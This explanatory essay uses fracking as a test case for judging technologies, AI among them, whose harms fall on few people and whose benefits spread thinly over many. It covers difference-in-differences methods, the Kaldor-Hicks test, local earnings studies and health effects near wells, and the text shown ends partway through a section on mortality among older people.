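# Judging AI in retrospect when harms are concentrated and benefits diffuse, with fracking as the test case

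## What is being judged when a technology is called a net gain?

Ex post accounting means adding up a technology's gains and losses after it has spread, and comparing the total with an estimate of what would have happened without it. The result is hardest to interpret when a few people or places suffer large losses and many millions each gain very little. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be a technology of this sort. A town beside a data centre, which houses the computers that train and run AI systems, lives with the noise and power lines, while people everywhere use the chatbots. Fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas that transformed American energy production after about 2005, raises the same difficulty. It is a useful test case because economists have had far longer to measure its effects than those of AI, and have had unusually good data.

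### What fracking is, and why economists can study it

Fracking, short for hydraulic fracturing, frees oil and gas from rock too dense for them to flow through. *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Hydraulic Fracturing* (Bartik, Currie and colleagues, 2016) describes the process. A crew drills down to a layer of shale, sometimes more than 10,000 feet below the surface, then turns the drill sideways and continues through the layer, often for another 10,000 feet. The crew then pumps in water, sand and chemicals under high pressure. The liquid cracks the shale, the sand keeps the cracks open, and the oil and gas flow up the pipe. Companies had fracked wells commercially as early as 1950, and horizontal wells were common by the late 1970s, according to *The Economics of Shale Gas Development* (Mason, Muehlenbachs and Olmstead, 2014). Drillers later learned to combine fracking with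 horizontal drilling cheaply enough to make shale profitable.

Annual US shale gas output then rose from about 1 trillion cubic feet in 2006 to 9.7 trillion in 2012. Fracked wells supplied less than 7 percent of the country's gas in 2000 and about 67 percent in 2015, according to *Hydraulically fractured wells provide two-thirds of U.S. natural gas production* (US Energy Information Administration [EIA], 2016). *Do Prior Residents Benefit from Energy Booms?* (Han, Winters and Betz, 2026) counts the non-vertical wells completed each year. That number began rising in the mid-2000s, peaked in 2014, fell in 2015 and 2016 as energy prices dropped, and has since fluctuated below its peak. Production continued, and by 2023 shale formations supplied about 78 percent of US dry gas, according to *How much shale gas is produced in the United States?* (EIA, 2024). The difference between drilling and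 production matters for any accounting because drilling brings crews, trucks and wages, while production brings royalties and cheap fuel for years afterwards. An economist who stopped counting in 2014 would record the drilling boom and none of the downturn.

Simply comparing US counties that have fracking with those that don't can't isolate its effects, because the two groups may also differ in their history of oil production, land prices or economic luck. They can differ politically too, as Pennsylvania embraced fracking while neighboring New York banned it. Bartik and colleagues instead compared counties by their geology, which residents had no influence over. The thickness and depth of a shale layer, and the heat it has absorbed over geological time, largely determine how much oil and gas a driller can recover from it. Using a consulting firm's index of such features, the four economists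 ranked the counties over each shale formation and compared the most promising quarter with the rest. Across 14 formations, that gave them 95 counties in the top group and 310 outside it. They could also use differences in timing, because drillers made fracking work in the Barnett shale of Texas by about 2001 and in other formations only years later. Christopher Knittel, one of the four, told the American Economic Association, for *Weighing the impacts of fracking* (2019), that suitable and unsuitable counties had looked very similar before the boom.

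Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. They take the change over time in an exposed group and subtract the change over the same years in an unexposed group:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose average earnings rise from $40,000 to $46,000 in counties with fracking, and from $40,000 to $43,000 in similar counties without it. The estimated effect of fracking is $3,000, since earnings would presumably have risen by the other $3,000 anyway. The estimate depends on the assumption that earnings in both groups would have risen by the same amount if nobody had drilled.

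The subtraction also removes any effect that is the same for both groups. If cheaper gas saves every American household $200 a year, fracking counties and all the others gain the same $200, so the estimate leaves it out. Researchers have to measure such national gains and losses by other means. Bartik and colleagues state that their estimates cover only local communities and leave out energy prices and the climate.

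AI has no close equivalent to shale as a basis for comparing places. A chatbot becomes available in nearly every county on the same day, and companies choose data centre sites for reasons, such as cheap land and power, that may also affect how a place fares. That is a reason to learn the methods on fracking, where they work best, before trying them on AI.

### Before, after and otherwise

People judge a technology ex ante when they use forecasts to decide about it in advance, as a state government might have done in 2008 when considering whether to allow drilling. They judge it ex post when they look back at what happened, as an economist does when comparing county incomes before and after the wells arrived. *Learning from Ex-Ante Ex-Post Cost-Benefit Comparisons* (Boardman, 1994), a study of a Canadian highway, adds an intermediate case, the "in medias res" analysis, which is made while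 the project is still under way. Any accounting of AI done now is of this kind. Researchers can measure some gains and losses that have already happened, but companies are still building the data centres and employers are still working out what to do with the software.

An analyst in 2026 knows what happened to a North Dakota county after drilling began, but no one will ever know what would have happened without it. That unobserved outcome is called the counterfactual, and anyone who claims that a technology did good or harm is assuming one, even if they have not thought about it. If violent crime rose by 10 percent in a drilling county and would have risen by 6 percent without drilling, fracking accounts for the remaining 4 percentage points.

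The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the same problem when it looks back at its own rules. Its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA, 2024) defines the baseline for comparison as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the rule. The counterfactual for fracking is therefore a United States that kept changing after 2005 without cheap shale gas, perhaps burning more coal, importing more fuel or building more wind turbines, rather than the country as it was in 2005. EPA admits that retrospective studies of its regulations are relatively rare, that many cover only part of the question, and that researchers have struggled with "how to form a reasonable counterfactual".

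A technology can also reasonably be compared with more than one alternative. Critics of fracking often compare it with fracking under stricter rules on how close to a house a company may drill or where it may store its wastewater, while defenders tend to compare it with no fracking at all. The two sides can therefore disagree even if both calculate correctly.

### Putting gains and losses into money

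Weighing a child's ill health against a lower heating bill requires a common unit, and economists use money. Their basic measure is willingness to pay, which EPA defines as the most a person would pay to get a change, or to avoid it, without ending up worse off. If a family near a well would pay at most $300 a year to be rid of the trucks, the trucks count as −$300 a year for that family. Quiet roads, safety and clean air are amenities, features of a place that residents value but cannot buy directly. Economists therefore have to infer willingness to pay for them from behaviour, such as what people will pay for a house on a quieter road.

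A companion measure, willingness to accept, is the least money the same family would take to put up with the trucks. The two can differ a good deal because the family's income and savings limit what it can pay to avoid a harm, but not what it might demand for enduring one.

For things people buy, the measure of gain is consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. A household that would have paid $1,000 for a winter's gas and receives a bill for $700 has a surplus of $300. If shale gas lowers the bill for the same amount of gas to $600, the surplus rises to $400, and the $100 difference is the household's gain from fracking. A free chatbot also gives its users a surplus, but it is hard to measure because there is no bill to start from.

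### Who gains and who loses

People often say that technologies like fracking have concentrated harms and diffuse benefits. A concentrated effect is large for each person affected and falls on few people, places or years. A diffuse effect is small for each person and spread over very many. Harms and benefits can each be concentrated or diffuse, so there are four combinations. The entries below show who belongs in each one, but not how large the effects are.

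| | Harms | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Fracking: babies whose mothers lived close to a well during pregnancy. AI: workers whose trade the software takes over; households beside a data centre. | Fracking: owners of mineral rights, who collect royalties. AI: shareholders of AI and chip companies; landowners who sell a site for a data centre. |
| Diffuse | Fracking: everyone exposed to a warmer climate. AI: electricity customers who each pay slightly more for a larger grid; everyone exposed to emissions from the extra power. | Fracking: households and firms that buy cheaper gas and electricity. AI: people who use chatbots, translation and coding tools at little or no cost. |

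The phrase "concentrated harms and diffuse benefits" covers the top left and bottom right cells and leaves out the other two. Without the top right cell, concentrated benefits, it is hard to understand why anybody in a drilling county would welcome the drillers. A landowner who holds the rights to the minerals underneath receives a share of the value of whatever comes up, which can be a large sum for one household. Bartik and colleagues point out that some homeowners do not own the minerals under their houses and so get no lease payments even when a company drills on or near their property. They also say that people who rent their homes and whose skills do not suit the new jobs, such as the elderly, may lose from a boom while their neighbours gain, and a county average does not show these differences.

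Leaving out the bottom left cell, diffuse harms, is a more serious mistake, because a harm too small for any one person to notice can still be large in total. For fracking, the obvious entry is the effect on the climate, which is fairly clearly diffuse, though it is much less clear whether it is a harm. Mason and colleagues note that shale gas displaces coal in power stations, which could reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Bartik and colleagues add that abundant fossil fuel may have weakened the incentive to invest in low-carbon energy, which would tend to raise them.

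The cells sort effects, and one person can experience effects from several of them. A rancher in Pennsylvania may collect royalties, pay less for heating, breathe the air beside the well and be affected by climate change like everyone else. A programmer may use an AI system every day and also lose a job to it. Effects can also be concentrated in time. A drilling boom may bring most of its wages and traffic within a few years, while the wells keep producing long after the crews have left.

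### Ninety million dollars

A simple example shows how economists combine the cells. Suppose a technology costs each of 1,000 people $10,000 and gives each of 100 million people $1. The sum is

(100,000,000 × $1) − (1,000 × $10,000) = $100 million − $10 million = +$90 million.

Most economists would call this technology a net gain because it passes the potential compensation test, also known as the Kaldor-Hicks test after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Under this test, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. If every winner here gave up ten cents, the total would be $10 million, enough to give each loser $10,000. The losers would be back where they started, and the winners would each be ninety cents ahead. Critics of the test most dislike that the technology passes even if nobody is compensated.

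*Wealth, Schmealth* (Hemel 2024) gives the formal version. Each person's "compensating variation" is the amount they could pay into a common pot after the change and be exactly as well off as before. It is positive for winners and negative for losers, who would need to take money out. The change passes if the amounts add up to more than zero. The $10,000 in the example must therefore be what each loser would need to be made whole (willingness to accept), not the most each could have afforded to pay to stop the technology. This distinction can decide the result, because the sum falls below zero if each loser needs more than $100,000, however little they could have paid.

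The figure is still more sensitive to the winners. Overstating every loser's loss by half changes the total by a few million dollars, but putting the typical winner's gain at $1 instead of ten cents turns a total of zero into +$90 million. That ninety-cent error is far less per year than most people would notice in their budgets. The total therefore depends mostly on the diffuse gains, which a comparison between exposed and unexposed places cannot detect.

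The choice of counterfactual can also determine whether the same outcome counts as a net gain or a net loss. If a stricter rule had spared half of the losers and cost each winner one cent, the gains would have been $99 million and the losses $5 million, for a net gain of $94 million. What actually happened was worth $90 million more than having no technology at all, but $4 million less than having the same technology under the stricter rule.

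Even with the right counterfactual and accurate measurements, the sum does not reflect who the losers are. EPA describes economic efficiency as making net benefits as large as possible, "irrespective of to whom those net benefits accrue". The total would be the same whether the 1,000 losers were the richest people in the country or the poorest, whether they had agreed to the risk or had never heard of it, and whether the winners had compensated them in full or not at all. So the question, for fracking and then for AI, is what a figure like +$90 million shows about a technology, and what else someone would have to find out before calling that technology good.

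## Did the places where fracking happened gain from it?

On average they did, at least while companies were drilling. In the 2019 published version of their study, Bartik and colleagues estimated the net gain at about $2,500 a year per household, or 4.9 percent of household income, in the counties best suited to fracking. That figure already subtracts roughly $1,400 a year for the loss in quality of local life from effects such as crime, traffic and noise, according to the American Economic Association. The economists inferred that loss from wages, house prices and the number of people who moved in. A county's gain did not necessarily go to the people who already lived there, because newcomers and commuters took many of the jobs.

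### Finding counties to compare

Counties above shale differed from the rest of the country before fracking began. In the January 2017 working paper version of their study, Bartik and colleagues compared ten characteristics of the two groups and found clear differences in nine. In 2000, income per person was about a quarter lower in the shale counties (0.279 lower in natural logarithms). The shale counties had also grown more slowly during the 1990s.

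The four economists also tried comparing counties over a productive formation with others in the same geological basin, but the gaps in income were even larger. Pairing each shale county with a similar county elsewhere also failed, especially for house prices. Other researchers had compared Pennsylvania with New York along the state border, which is a neat solution but covers only one formation.

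Comparing counties over the same formation worked much better. The counties with the most promising rock matched their neighbours in 2000 and in growth over the previous decade, except that they already produced more oil and gas, probably because good shale often lies near conventional oil fields.

The economists dated the start of fracking in each formation to when the public learned that it worked there, usually from a company's call with investors or an announcement about production. By the end of 2009 companies had started in ten of the 14 formations. The economists counted years from each formation's start and compared promising counties with the others over the same shale in the same year. Their main estimates use only the nine formations where fracking had begun by 2008, which include 65 promising counties with enough years of data.

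Income and employment were already rising faster in the promising counties before fracking began, so the economists estimated how far each county departed from its earlier path instead of crediting fracking with the whole rise. Fracking also affected the comparison counties, because companies drilled in some of them and some of their residents worked in the drilling counties next door. Both would make the measured effect of fracking too small.

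### Income, jobs, houses and crime

Three years after fracking began, a promising county was producing about $400 million more oil and gas a year than it otherwise would have. In the published results, as the American Economic Association reports them, total income rose by 3.3 to 6.1 percent, employment by 3.7 to 5.5 percent, salaries by 5.4 to 11 percent and house prices by 5.7 percent. These gains are sizeable for a whole county but small compared with the value of the extra oil and gas. The typical promising county had about 22,000 residents before fracking, so the extra production was worth roughly $19,000 per person a year. Most of that money paid for the drilling or went to companies and owners elsewhere.

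In their 2017 working paper, Bartik and colleagues estimated that employment in mining and natural resources rose by more than 40 percent, with smaller increases in construction and transport, and they found no industry with a clear decline. Local governments collected 15.5 percent more revenue and spent 12.9 percent more. Spending on public safety rose by about 20 percent, while spending per school pupil hardly changed. House prices rose by 23 percent in the Bakken formation of North Dakota and Montana and by 9 percent in the Marcellus, which lies largely under Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Ohio. The economists found no comparable gains in the other eight formations they examined separately.

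The evidence on crime is weaker. Every version of the estimate showed a rise in violent crime, but the estimates were so noisy that the true effect could be zero. Police agencies do not have to report crimes to the FBI, and only 56 of the promising counties had usable records. Crime may also have been on a different trend in these counties before drilling began. But Bartik and colleagues point out that the extra spending on public safety should also count as a cost, even if hiring more police kept crime from rising.

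The researchers could not measure air quality because only 13 of the 65 promising counties had complete data from air monitors for 2000 to 2011. They also could not price each amenity separately, so they looked for a way to value all of them together.

### A price for everything that got worse

The method depends on the idea that people compare places before they decide where to live. In the model that Bartik and colleagues adapted from earlier work on cities, a household cares about its wages, the cost of housing, local amenities and its own ties to a place, such as family nearby or the expense of moving. Leaving out the personal ties, the value of living in a county is

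ln w − β ln r + α ln A

Here w is the household's wage income, r is the rent, A is all amenities combined, α is the weight people give to amenities, and β is the share of income spent on housing. If rents rise by 10 percent, a family that spends half its income on housing is about 5 percent worse off.

Now suppose the county becomes more attractive. People elsewhere start to move in, beginning with those who have the weakest ties to where they live. Each further group needs a bigger attraction to make it leave home. The number s measures how strong these ties are. If s were zero, everyone would move for the slightest advantage. With s = 0.40, living in the county has to become better by an amount worth about 0.4 percent of income for its population to grow by 1 percent. Moving stops when the next person in line no longer thinks it worthwhile, and at that point

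s × Δ ln N = Δ ln w − β × Δ ln r + α × Δ ln A

where N is the population and Δ means "the change in". The left side is how much better the county must have become, judging by how many people came. The right side lists the reasons: higher wages, minus dearer housing, plus any change in amenities. The economists could estimate everything in this equation except the last term, so they solved for it:

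willingness to pay for amenities = s × Δ ln N − (Δ ln w − β × Δ ln r)

In the working paper, wage income per household rose by 7.5 percent, house prices by 5.7 percent and population by 2.7 percent. The economists set s at 0.40 and β at 0.65.

- Attraction that the new arrivals imply: 0.40 × 2.7 = 1.1 percent of income.
- Rise in wages after housing costs: 7.5 − 0.65 × 5.7 = 3.8 percent.
- Willingness to pay for amenities: 1.1 − 3.8 = −2.7 percent of wage income, or −$964 a year per household.

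If only pay and housing had changed, a 3.8 percent rise in real wages should have drawn in far more people. Alexander Bartik told the American Economic Association that quality of life must have fallen enough to explain why more people did not come.

The value of 0.65 for β looks high, since surveys find that American households spend 30 to 40 percent of their budgets on housing. The economists use the larger number because they measure the share against wages alone and because rents also stand in for other local prices, such as those in shops. With β at 0.35, the result is −4.4 percent instead of −2.7 percent. Changing s matters less, because it multiplies a population change of only 2.7 percent. Earlier research put s between 0.27 and 0.57, which gives results from −3.1 to −2.3 percent. Using rents instead of house prices, which rose more, increases the loss to $1,582 a year. All of these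 choices produce a loss of amenities, but its size is fairly uncertain.

The net gain to the community then takes one more step:

net gain = extra wages + extra income from property and investments + willingness to pay for amenities

Housing costs cancel out because each extra dollar a tenant pays goes to a landlord, and the economists count landlords too, even those who live elsewhere. Property income includes mineral royalties.

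In the 2017 working paper, the net gain was $1,300 to $1,900 a year per household. The published version replaced this with a net gain of $2,500 and an amenity loss of $1,400, which together imply that income rose by about $3,900. The decline in quality of life therefore offset more than a third of the extra income. Adding the amenity loss from one version to the net gain from the other would give a meaningless total.

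The average also covers ten shale regions whose published net gains range from more than $10,000 a year to roughly zero. The American Economic Association gives $11,700 for parts of North Dakota and Montana and $3,700 for Oklahoma. Christopher Knittel said that a mayor reading the average should worry, because "I don't know if I'm going to get a bad draw." With only ten regions, it is hard to say why some gained more than others. In the working paper, income tended to rise more where the wells produced oil rather than gas and where fewer people lived, but neither pattern was strong.

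### What the estimate takes for granted

Several assumptions lie behind the $2,500, and the economists state most of them openly:

- Residents know how fracking affects them now and how it will affect them later. If they were unaware of a risk to their health, their decisions about moving and buying houses would not reflect it, and the true loss would be larger.
- All workers are alike, whatever their age or skills.
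- The extra income went to households that were already living in the county.
- Values of s and β that come from research on other places and periods apply equally well to rural shale counties, and do not differ between North Dakota and Texas.
- Rents or house prices are a good guide to the cost of living locally.

The estimated gain also depends on the model. An older model, published by Roback in 1982, assumes no moving costs and a fixed stock of houses, so the whole gain shows up in property values. In the working paper, Bartik and colleagues applied both models to the 65 counties and assumed that the annual gains would last forever. Both showed a total gain, of $44 billion to $64 billion with their own model and $10.4 billion with Roback's.

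The average gain can also be positive when most people lose. If three households in ten gained $10,000 a year and the other seven each lost about $700, the average gain would still be about $2,500. In slides from October 2018, Bartik and colleagues warned that fracking may not make most residents better off even where the average gain is positive. Their data describe counties rather than households, so they could not count how many households lost.

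### Did the people who were already there get the money?

The assumption about original households is the easiest to doubt. Suppose 1,000 households each earn $40,000, and 27 new households move in for drilling jobs that pay $80,000. Average earnings rise to about $41,050, an increase of 2.6 percent, although no original household earns more. The 27 newcomers match the population growth in the working paper, which found that wage income per household rose by 7.5 percent, so newcomers on double pay could explain about a third of the rise. They would explain more if some original residents left, because arrivals would then exceed net growth.

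To avoid this problem, Han and colleagues grouped people by county of birth, which they identified by linking census surveys to Social Security records. They studied Americans aged 25 to 54 who were born outside metropolitan areas. They compared people born in counties with a high density of fracked wells with people born in counties that had no fracked wells and lay more than 100 miles from any heavily fracked county. Because birthplace is fixed, workers who move in during a boom do not change the makeup of either group.

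From 2000 to 2005, the difference in earnings growth between people born in the fracking counties and the comparison group was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. From 2010 to 2014, people born in the fracking counties earned over 8 percent more than they would have if their earnings had followed the comparison group's path. The gain peaked in 2015 at nearly 10 percent (0.093 in logarithms). The survey covers earnings over the previous 12 months, so the 2015 figure partly reflects 2014, when drilling was at its height. The gain then shrank as companies drilled fewer wells, but it stayed positive and was statistically distinguishable from zero in every later year except 2021, during the pandemic. From 2000 to 2022, it averaged about 5 percent.

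People born in fracking counties were more likely to have work in every year from 2006 to 2014, by 2.3 percentage points at the peak in 2009 and by 1.5 points in 2014. After that, the advantage disappeared. One possible reason is that companies could keep raising production with fewer people, because output per worker, by the economists' calculation, grew nearly fourfold in oil and 2.5-fold in gas.

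The $2,500 annual gain probably overstates what the same counties gained a decade later, because the income data in the working paper by Bartik and colleagues stop at 2012, when drilling was still increasing. Trucks and noise also became less common, so some of the loss of amenities must have shrunk along with wages, though neither study measured how much. Still, the downturn was milder than some earlier ones. Han and colleagues contrast it with research on the American oil boom of the 1970s and early 1980s, which found that residents of oil counties earned more during the boom and less during the bust. They suggest that cheap drilling technology proved more durable than the high prices that OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, had created by restricting supply.

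The gains reached well beyond the oil industry. The earnings effect peaked at 0.078 among people who did not work in mining, which includes oil and gas, and reached 0.116 among restaurant and retail workers in 2011. Employers such as supermarkets and fast-food chains had to pay more because they were competing with drilling companies for workers, and drillers spending their wages in town brought in extra customers. Some locals also left restaurant and shop jobs for better ones. The benefits were larger for men, for people without a university degree, and often for people under 25.

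Bartik and colleagues compared counties that were very similar but close enough for fracking in one to affect the other. Han and colleagues chose comparison counties too far away for that, which made the groups less alike. In 2000, before the boom, 75 percent of people born in the fracking counties had jobs, against 80 percent in the comparison group, and those with earnings earned about 5 percent less. Their method accounts for a constant gap, but not for one that would have changed without fracking. The only check on that is the thin surveys of 2001 to 2004, which show little difference in trends. Since the two designs are open to different errors and both find clear gains in the boom years, newcomers are unlikely to account for all of the local gain.

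The birth-county figures may understate the effect on those who stayed. Only 56 percent of people born in the fracking counties were living in a fracking county in 2000, so the estimates average stayers with many people who had left. When Han and colleagues separated the two groups, people who still lived in their birth county gained most and those who had moved far away gained least. They treat this as only suggestive, because people who expect to do well in a place are more likely to stay there.

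### Jobs for outsiders

Han and colleagues, however, cite three earlier studies, two of Appalachian shale and one of Alaskan oil, which found that most of the new jobs in a boom went to nonresidents. Official figures may also overstate the share of jobs that went to locals, since a worker from elsewhere who rents a flat near the rig is counted as a resident.

More detailed figures come from *Drill Here, Drill Now, Pay Less* (2025), a study of 210 counties in Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia between 2001 and 2020. Its author used records of where people live and where they work to divide the jobs that came with oil and gas into three kinds. Per 100,000 barrels of oil, or the equivalent in gas, the results were:

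| Who held the job | Extra jobs | Extra earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Residents working in their home county | No gain | No measurable gain |
| Residents commuting to another county | About 8 | $525,000 |
| Nonresidents working in the county | About 12 | $1.19 million |

Residents received about 30 cents of each extra dollar earned. Some of those who gained worked for suppliers and contractors based elsewhere, because remote counties often lack the firms that drilling requires.

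These results only partly agree with those for people born in fracking counties. Most new jobs could go to nonresidents while most residents still earn more, for example if an outsider takes a drilling job and a local cook gets a raise. But then residents who worked in their home counties should also have earned more, and *Drill Here, Drill Now, Pay Less* found no measurable gain for them. Region may explain part of the difference, since gas dominates the three Appalachian states, while the national estimates include the oil counties of North Dakota and Texas, where fracking raised incomes more. The measures also differ. One is total earnings per barrel, and the other is the average earnings of a person born in the county.

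The definition of a resident also affects the result. *Causal effects of the fracking boom on long‐term resident workers* (Winters, Cai and colleagues, 2021) found clear gains in employment and earnings for people born and still living in the same state. By that definition, a Texas-born engineer who lives in Houston and flies to a drilling site in west Texas is a local, though people living near the site probably wouldn't consider the engineer one.

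Wages that commuters take home to another county do not benefit the county deciding whether to allow drilling, but they count in full in a national account because someone in the country earned them. The same study could therefore support a ban in one county and count in favour of fracking nationally.

### Pupils who went to work early

High wages for unskilled work can tempt teenagers to leave school, so a boom may look better while it lasts than it does twenty years later. In *Natural Resource Booms, Human Capital, and Earnings*, Kovalenko (2023) tested this by linking the records of every Texas public school pupil who entered ninth grade between 1996 and 2016 to later earnings. She assigned pupils to the district they attended in sixth grade so that the children of migrating oil workers could not distort the results.

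Where pupils had more exposure to fracking, absence rates rose by 0.2 percentage points, the share repeating a grade rose by 1 point, and graduation rates fell by 1.1 points. Nearly all of the change came from the pupils with the weakest academic records, whose employment and earnings also rose most, mainly in shops and restaurants. The strongest pupils' schooling did not suffer, and college enrolment did not change, so the boom mostly drew pupils out of school who would not have gone to college anyway.

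Despite the missing diplomas, the weaker pupils in fracking areas were still earning more than similar pupils elsewhere at ages 24 and 25, particularly when oil prices were high. Even those who reached working age at the end of the boom were no worse off than their counterparts. The evidence so far therefore does not support counting the missing diplomas as a financial loss alongside the earnings gains. They could still become one later, since a worker of 25 has about forty years left in which an employer may close or start asking for a diploma.

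## What harms fell on people living near the wells?

People living within about three kilometres of a fracked well faced health risks that barely show in county figures. The strongest evidence concerns newborns, because hospitals weigh nearly every baby and researchers can use the date of birth and length of pregnancy to tell whether the mother was pregnant before or after drilling began near her home. An older person's heart attack is much harder to link to drilling, since it may reflect fifty years of work, diet and smoking.

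### Low birth weight

Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Katherine Meckel published the best-known study of these births in 2017, using records of more than 1.1 million births in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2013. According to the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, they compared babies born to mothers living near a drilling site with those born to mothers living further away, before and after drilling began. This is again a difference-in-differences design, but it compares homes a few kilometres apart instead of whole counties. Currie and Greenstone also worked on the county estimates by Bartik and colleagues.

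Babies born to mothers living within 1 km of a fracking site were 25 percent more likely to have low birth weight, meaning less than 2,500 grams (5.5 pounds). The West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *Study Documents Consequences for Babies Born to Mothers Living Close to Fracking* reports that the share rose from 6.5 to 8.1 percent of births, or about 16 more small babies in every 1,000. Between 1 and 3 km the effect was a third to a half as large, and beyond 3 km researchers found little or none. Princeton University's *Hydraulic Fracturing Negatively Impacts Infant Health* (2017) explains that such babies run a higher risk of dying in infancy, and of asthma, low test scores and low earnings later on. Some of the harm therefore appears decades after the drilling ends.

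Of the nearly 4 million babies born in the United States each year, the institute estimates that about 29,000 are born within 1 km of a fracking site and 95,500 within 3 km. If the Pennsylvania rates held everywhere, fracking would add roughly 800 to 1,000 low-weight births a year.

Mothers who live near wells may differ from those who don't. If drilling makes nearby houses cheaper, for example, poorer families may move in, and their babies may be smaller for other reasons. The economists allowed for each mother's age, education and marital status, but had no data on income, smoking or drinking. They also compared siblings, one conceived before drilling and one after, because many of a mother's characteristics stay the same from one pregnancy to the next.

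The sibling comparison found no statistically significant effect. Resources' *What to make of the newest study* considered it the better of the two designs and called the study a "yellow flag" rather than a red one. But the comparison included only 594 pairs of siblings. At the rates above, about 39 of the 594 unexposed babies would have low birth weight, against about 48 of the exposed ones. Chance alone often produces a gap that large in samples this small, so the comparison could neither confirm nor overturn the main result.

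The reviewers also objected that the effect was smaller between 1 and 2 km than between 2 and 3 km, which is odd if harm fades with distance. They also complained that the economists counted a mother as exposed if a company had drilled nearby at any time in the ten years before she conceived. Drilling and fracturing a well takes thousands of truck trips and dozens of diesel engines running around the clock, while a well already in production is much quieter. Lumping the two together probably understates the harm.

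Researchers elsewhere have mostly found harm as well. Hill (2022), in *The Impact of Oil and Gas Extraction on Infant Health*, found more premature and low-weight births near wells in Colorado. Aker, Friesen and colleagues (2024), in *The human health effects of unconventional oil and gas development (UOGD)*, reviewed 52 studies. Of the 24 that dealt with births, 22 reported at least one significant harm. Chance can't produce 22 out of 24, but the count overstates the evidence a little, because the reviewers recorded a harm if any outcome at any level of exposure reached significance. A researcher who ran 16 independent tests on something harmless would still have about a one in three chance of finding a significant harm.

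The studies also disagree about which harms occur. In Pennsylvania, Casey and colleagues found more premature births near wells but no effect on birth weight, while Stacy and colleagues found lighter babies but no increase in premature births. McKenzie and colleagues found heavier babies and more heart defects near wells in Colorado. Several teams found no increase in cleft lip and palate. Aker and colleagues did not formally grade the quality of the studies, so their tally counts careful and crude designs equally.

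### Why a county average hides the harm

The damage fades within a few kilometres of a well, so it nearly disappears in a county average. In a hypothetical county with 1,000 births a year, 50 are within 1 km of a well and another 100 are between 1 and 3 km away. Without drilling, 6.5 percent of babies would have low birth weight at every distance. Drilling adds 1.6 percentage points within 1 km and 0.7 points between 1 and 3 km.

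| Distance from nearest well | Births | Low-weight births without drilling | Low-weight births with drilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 km | 50 | 3.25 | 4.05 |
| 1 to 3 km | 100 | 6.50 | 7.20 |
| Beyond 3 km | 850 | 55.25 | 55.25 |
| Whole county | 1,000 | 65.00 | 66.50 |

The risk rises by about 25 percent for the nearest families and by 2.3 percent for the county. Nobody could spot an extra 1.5 babies a year in one county's records, because chance alone moves the yearly number up or down by about eight.

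In *The relationship between oil production and infant health outcomes* (2026), Noghanibehambari, Salari and colleagues studied births in 19 states from 1990 to 2020, using the same geological index as Bartik and colleagues. They found that fracking reduced average birth weight in exposed counties by about 10 grams and made low birth weight 2 to 3 percent more common. Currie and her co-authors had found a larger loss of 39 grams within 1 km of a well.

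Distance only partly explains the smaller figure. Drilling also raised local incomes, which may have improved the health of some mothers and babies, and a county comparison measures only the net effect. Noghanibehambari and colleagues therefore think their estimate understates the damage from pollution.

### Water, air or noise

Currie and her co-authors measured how far people lived from wells but not what they breathed or drank. Meckel said at the time that nobody knew whether the pollution came through air or water, or from chemicals on the site or traffic. Pam Factor-Litvak, an epidemiologist at Columbia University who was not involved in the study, suggested in Science News' *Fracking linked to low birth weight in Pennsylvania babies* that stress from noise and constant trucks might be responsible. The cause matters for policy because a utility can treat polluted water or change its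 source, but that won't help a family kept awake by trucks.

In an early study, Osborn and colleagues sampled 60 private water wells in north-eastern Pennsylvania in 2011. They found 17 times as much methane in wells within 1 km of a gas well as in those further away, but no fracturing fluid. Methane in drinking water is not very toxic, according to *Critical evaluation of human health risks due to hydraulic fracturing* (Wollin, Damm and colleagues, 2020), but it can be a sign that a gas well is leaking.

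Elaine Hill and Lala Ma found a way to separate water from everything else that happens near a drilling site. A household on public water may live far from any gas well and still drink from a source with a gas well beside it. In Hill and Ma (2017), in *Does Shale Gas Development Impact Infant Health through Drinking Water?*, an early draft, they set out the method:

- They matched each Pennsylvania mother's address to her public water system, and each system to the places where it draws groundwater.
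- They counted the gas wells that companies drilled within 1 km of those sources during her pregnancy.
- They used wells further away, but still within 10 km, to capture anything else about drilling that might affect births in the area, such as heavier traffic.
- They repeated the analysis without mothers who lived within 1 km of a gas well, so that noise and fumes at home could not explain the result.
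- They allowed for drilling permits, which follow the local economy but do not pollute the water.

Hill and Ma also had data on smoking, which Currie and her co-authors lacked. In the published version, *Drinking water, fracking, and infant health* (2022), Hill and Ma conclude that drilling worsened both public drinking water and infant health. According to Noghanibehambari and colleagues' summary, each extra well within 1 km of a water source reduced birth weight by about 25 grams and shortened pregnancy by about one day. Hill and Ma may have missed some contamination, because the water samples were taken after treatment and covered only regulated chemicals. Few families were exposed in this way; in the 2017 draft, about 1 percent of births were to mothers whose water came from a source close to a new gas well.

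Water can apparently do harm even when it meets legal standards. DiSalvo and Hill studied contamination of Pennsylvania's public water from any cause, excluding births where the water had broken a health rule. Moving from the cleanest tenth of the remaining water to the dirtiest tenth raised the rate of low birth weight by 12 percent and of premature birth by 17 percent. This makes it less reassuring that pollution near wells is often below safety thresholds, as Wollin and colleagues note in their review of the toxicology. They count more than 1,100 chemicals in fracturing fluids, some of which cause cancer, and call for better studies of people.

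Noghanibehambari and colleagues also found more ozone, sulphur dioxide and fine particles in counties with fracking, pollution that Bartik and colleagues had been unable to measure. Polluted air and water could both do harm, but the studies so far don't show how much each contributes.

### Older people

The largest study of deaths is *Exposure to unconventional oil and gas development and all-cause mortality*, by Li, Dominici and colleagues (2022). They followed more than 15 million people aged 65 and over who had Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and lived in the main fracking regions between 2001 and 2015. For each ZIP code and year, they calculated how close the wells were and how much of the wells' pollution the wind would have carried there.

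People living closest to wells had a 2.5 percent higher risk of dying than people who did not live near any, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Living near or downwind of unconventional oil and gas development* (2022). If 40 in every 1,000 older people would otherwise die in a year, that increase means one more death. The risk was also higher downwind of wells than upwind. Trucks, noise and money from leases should affect both sides of a well about equally, so the difference suggests that something in the air is partly responsible.

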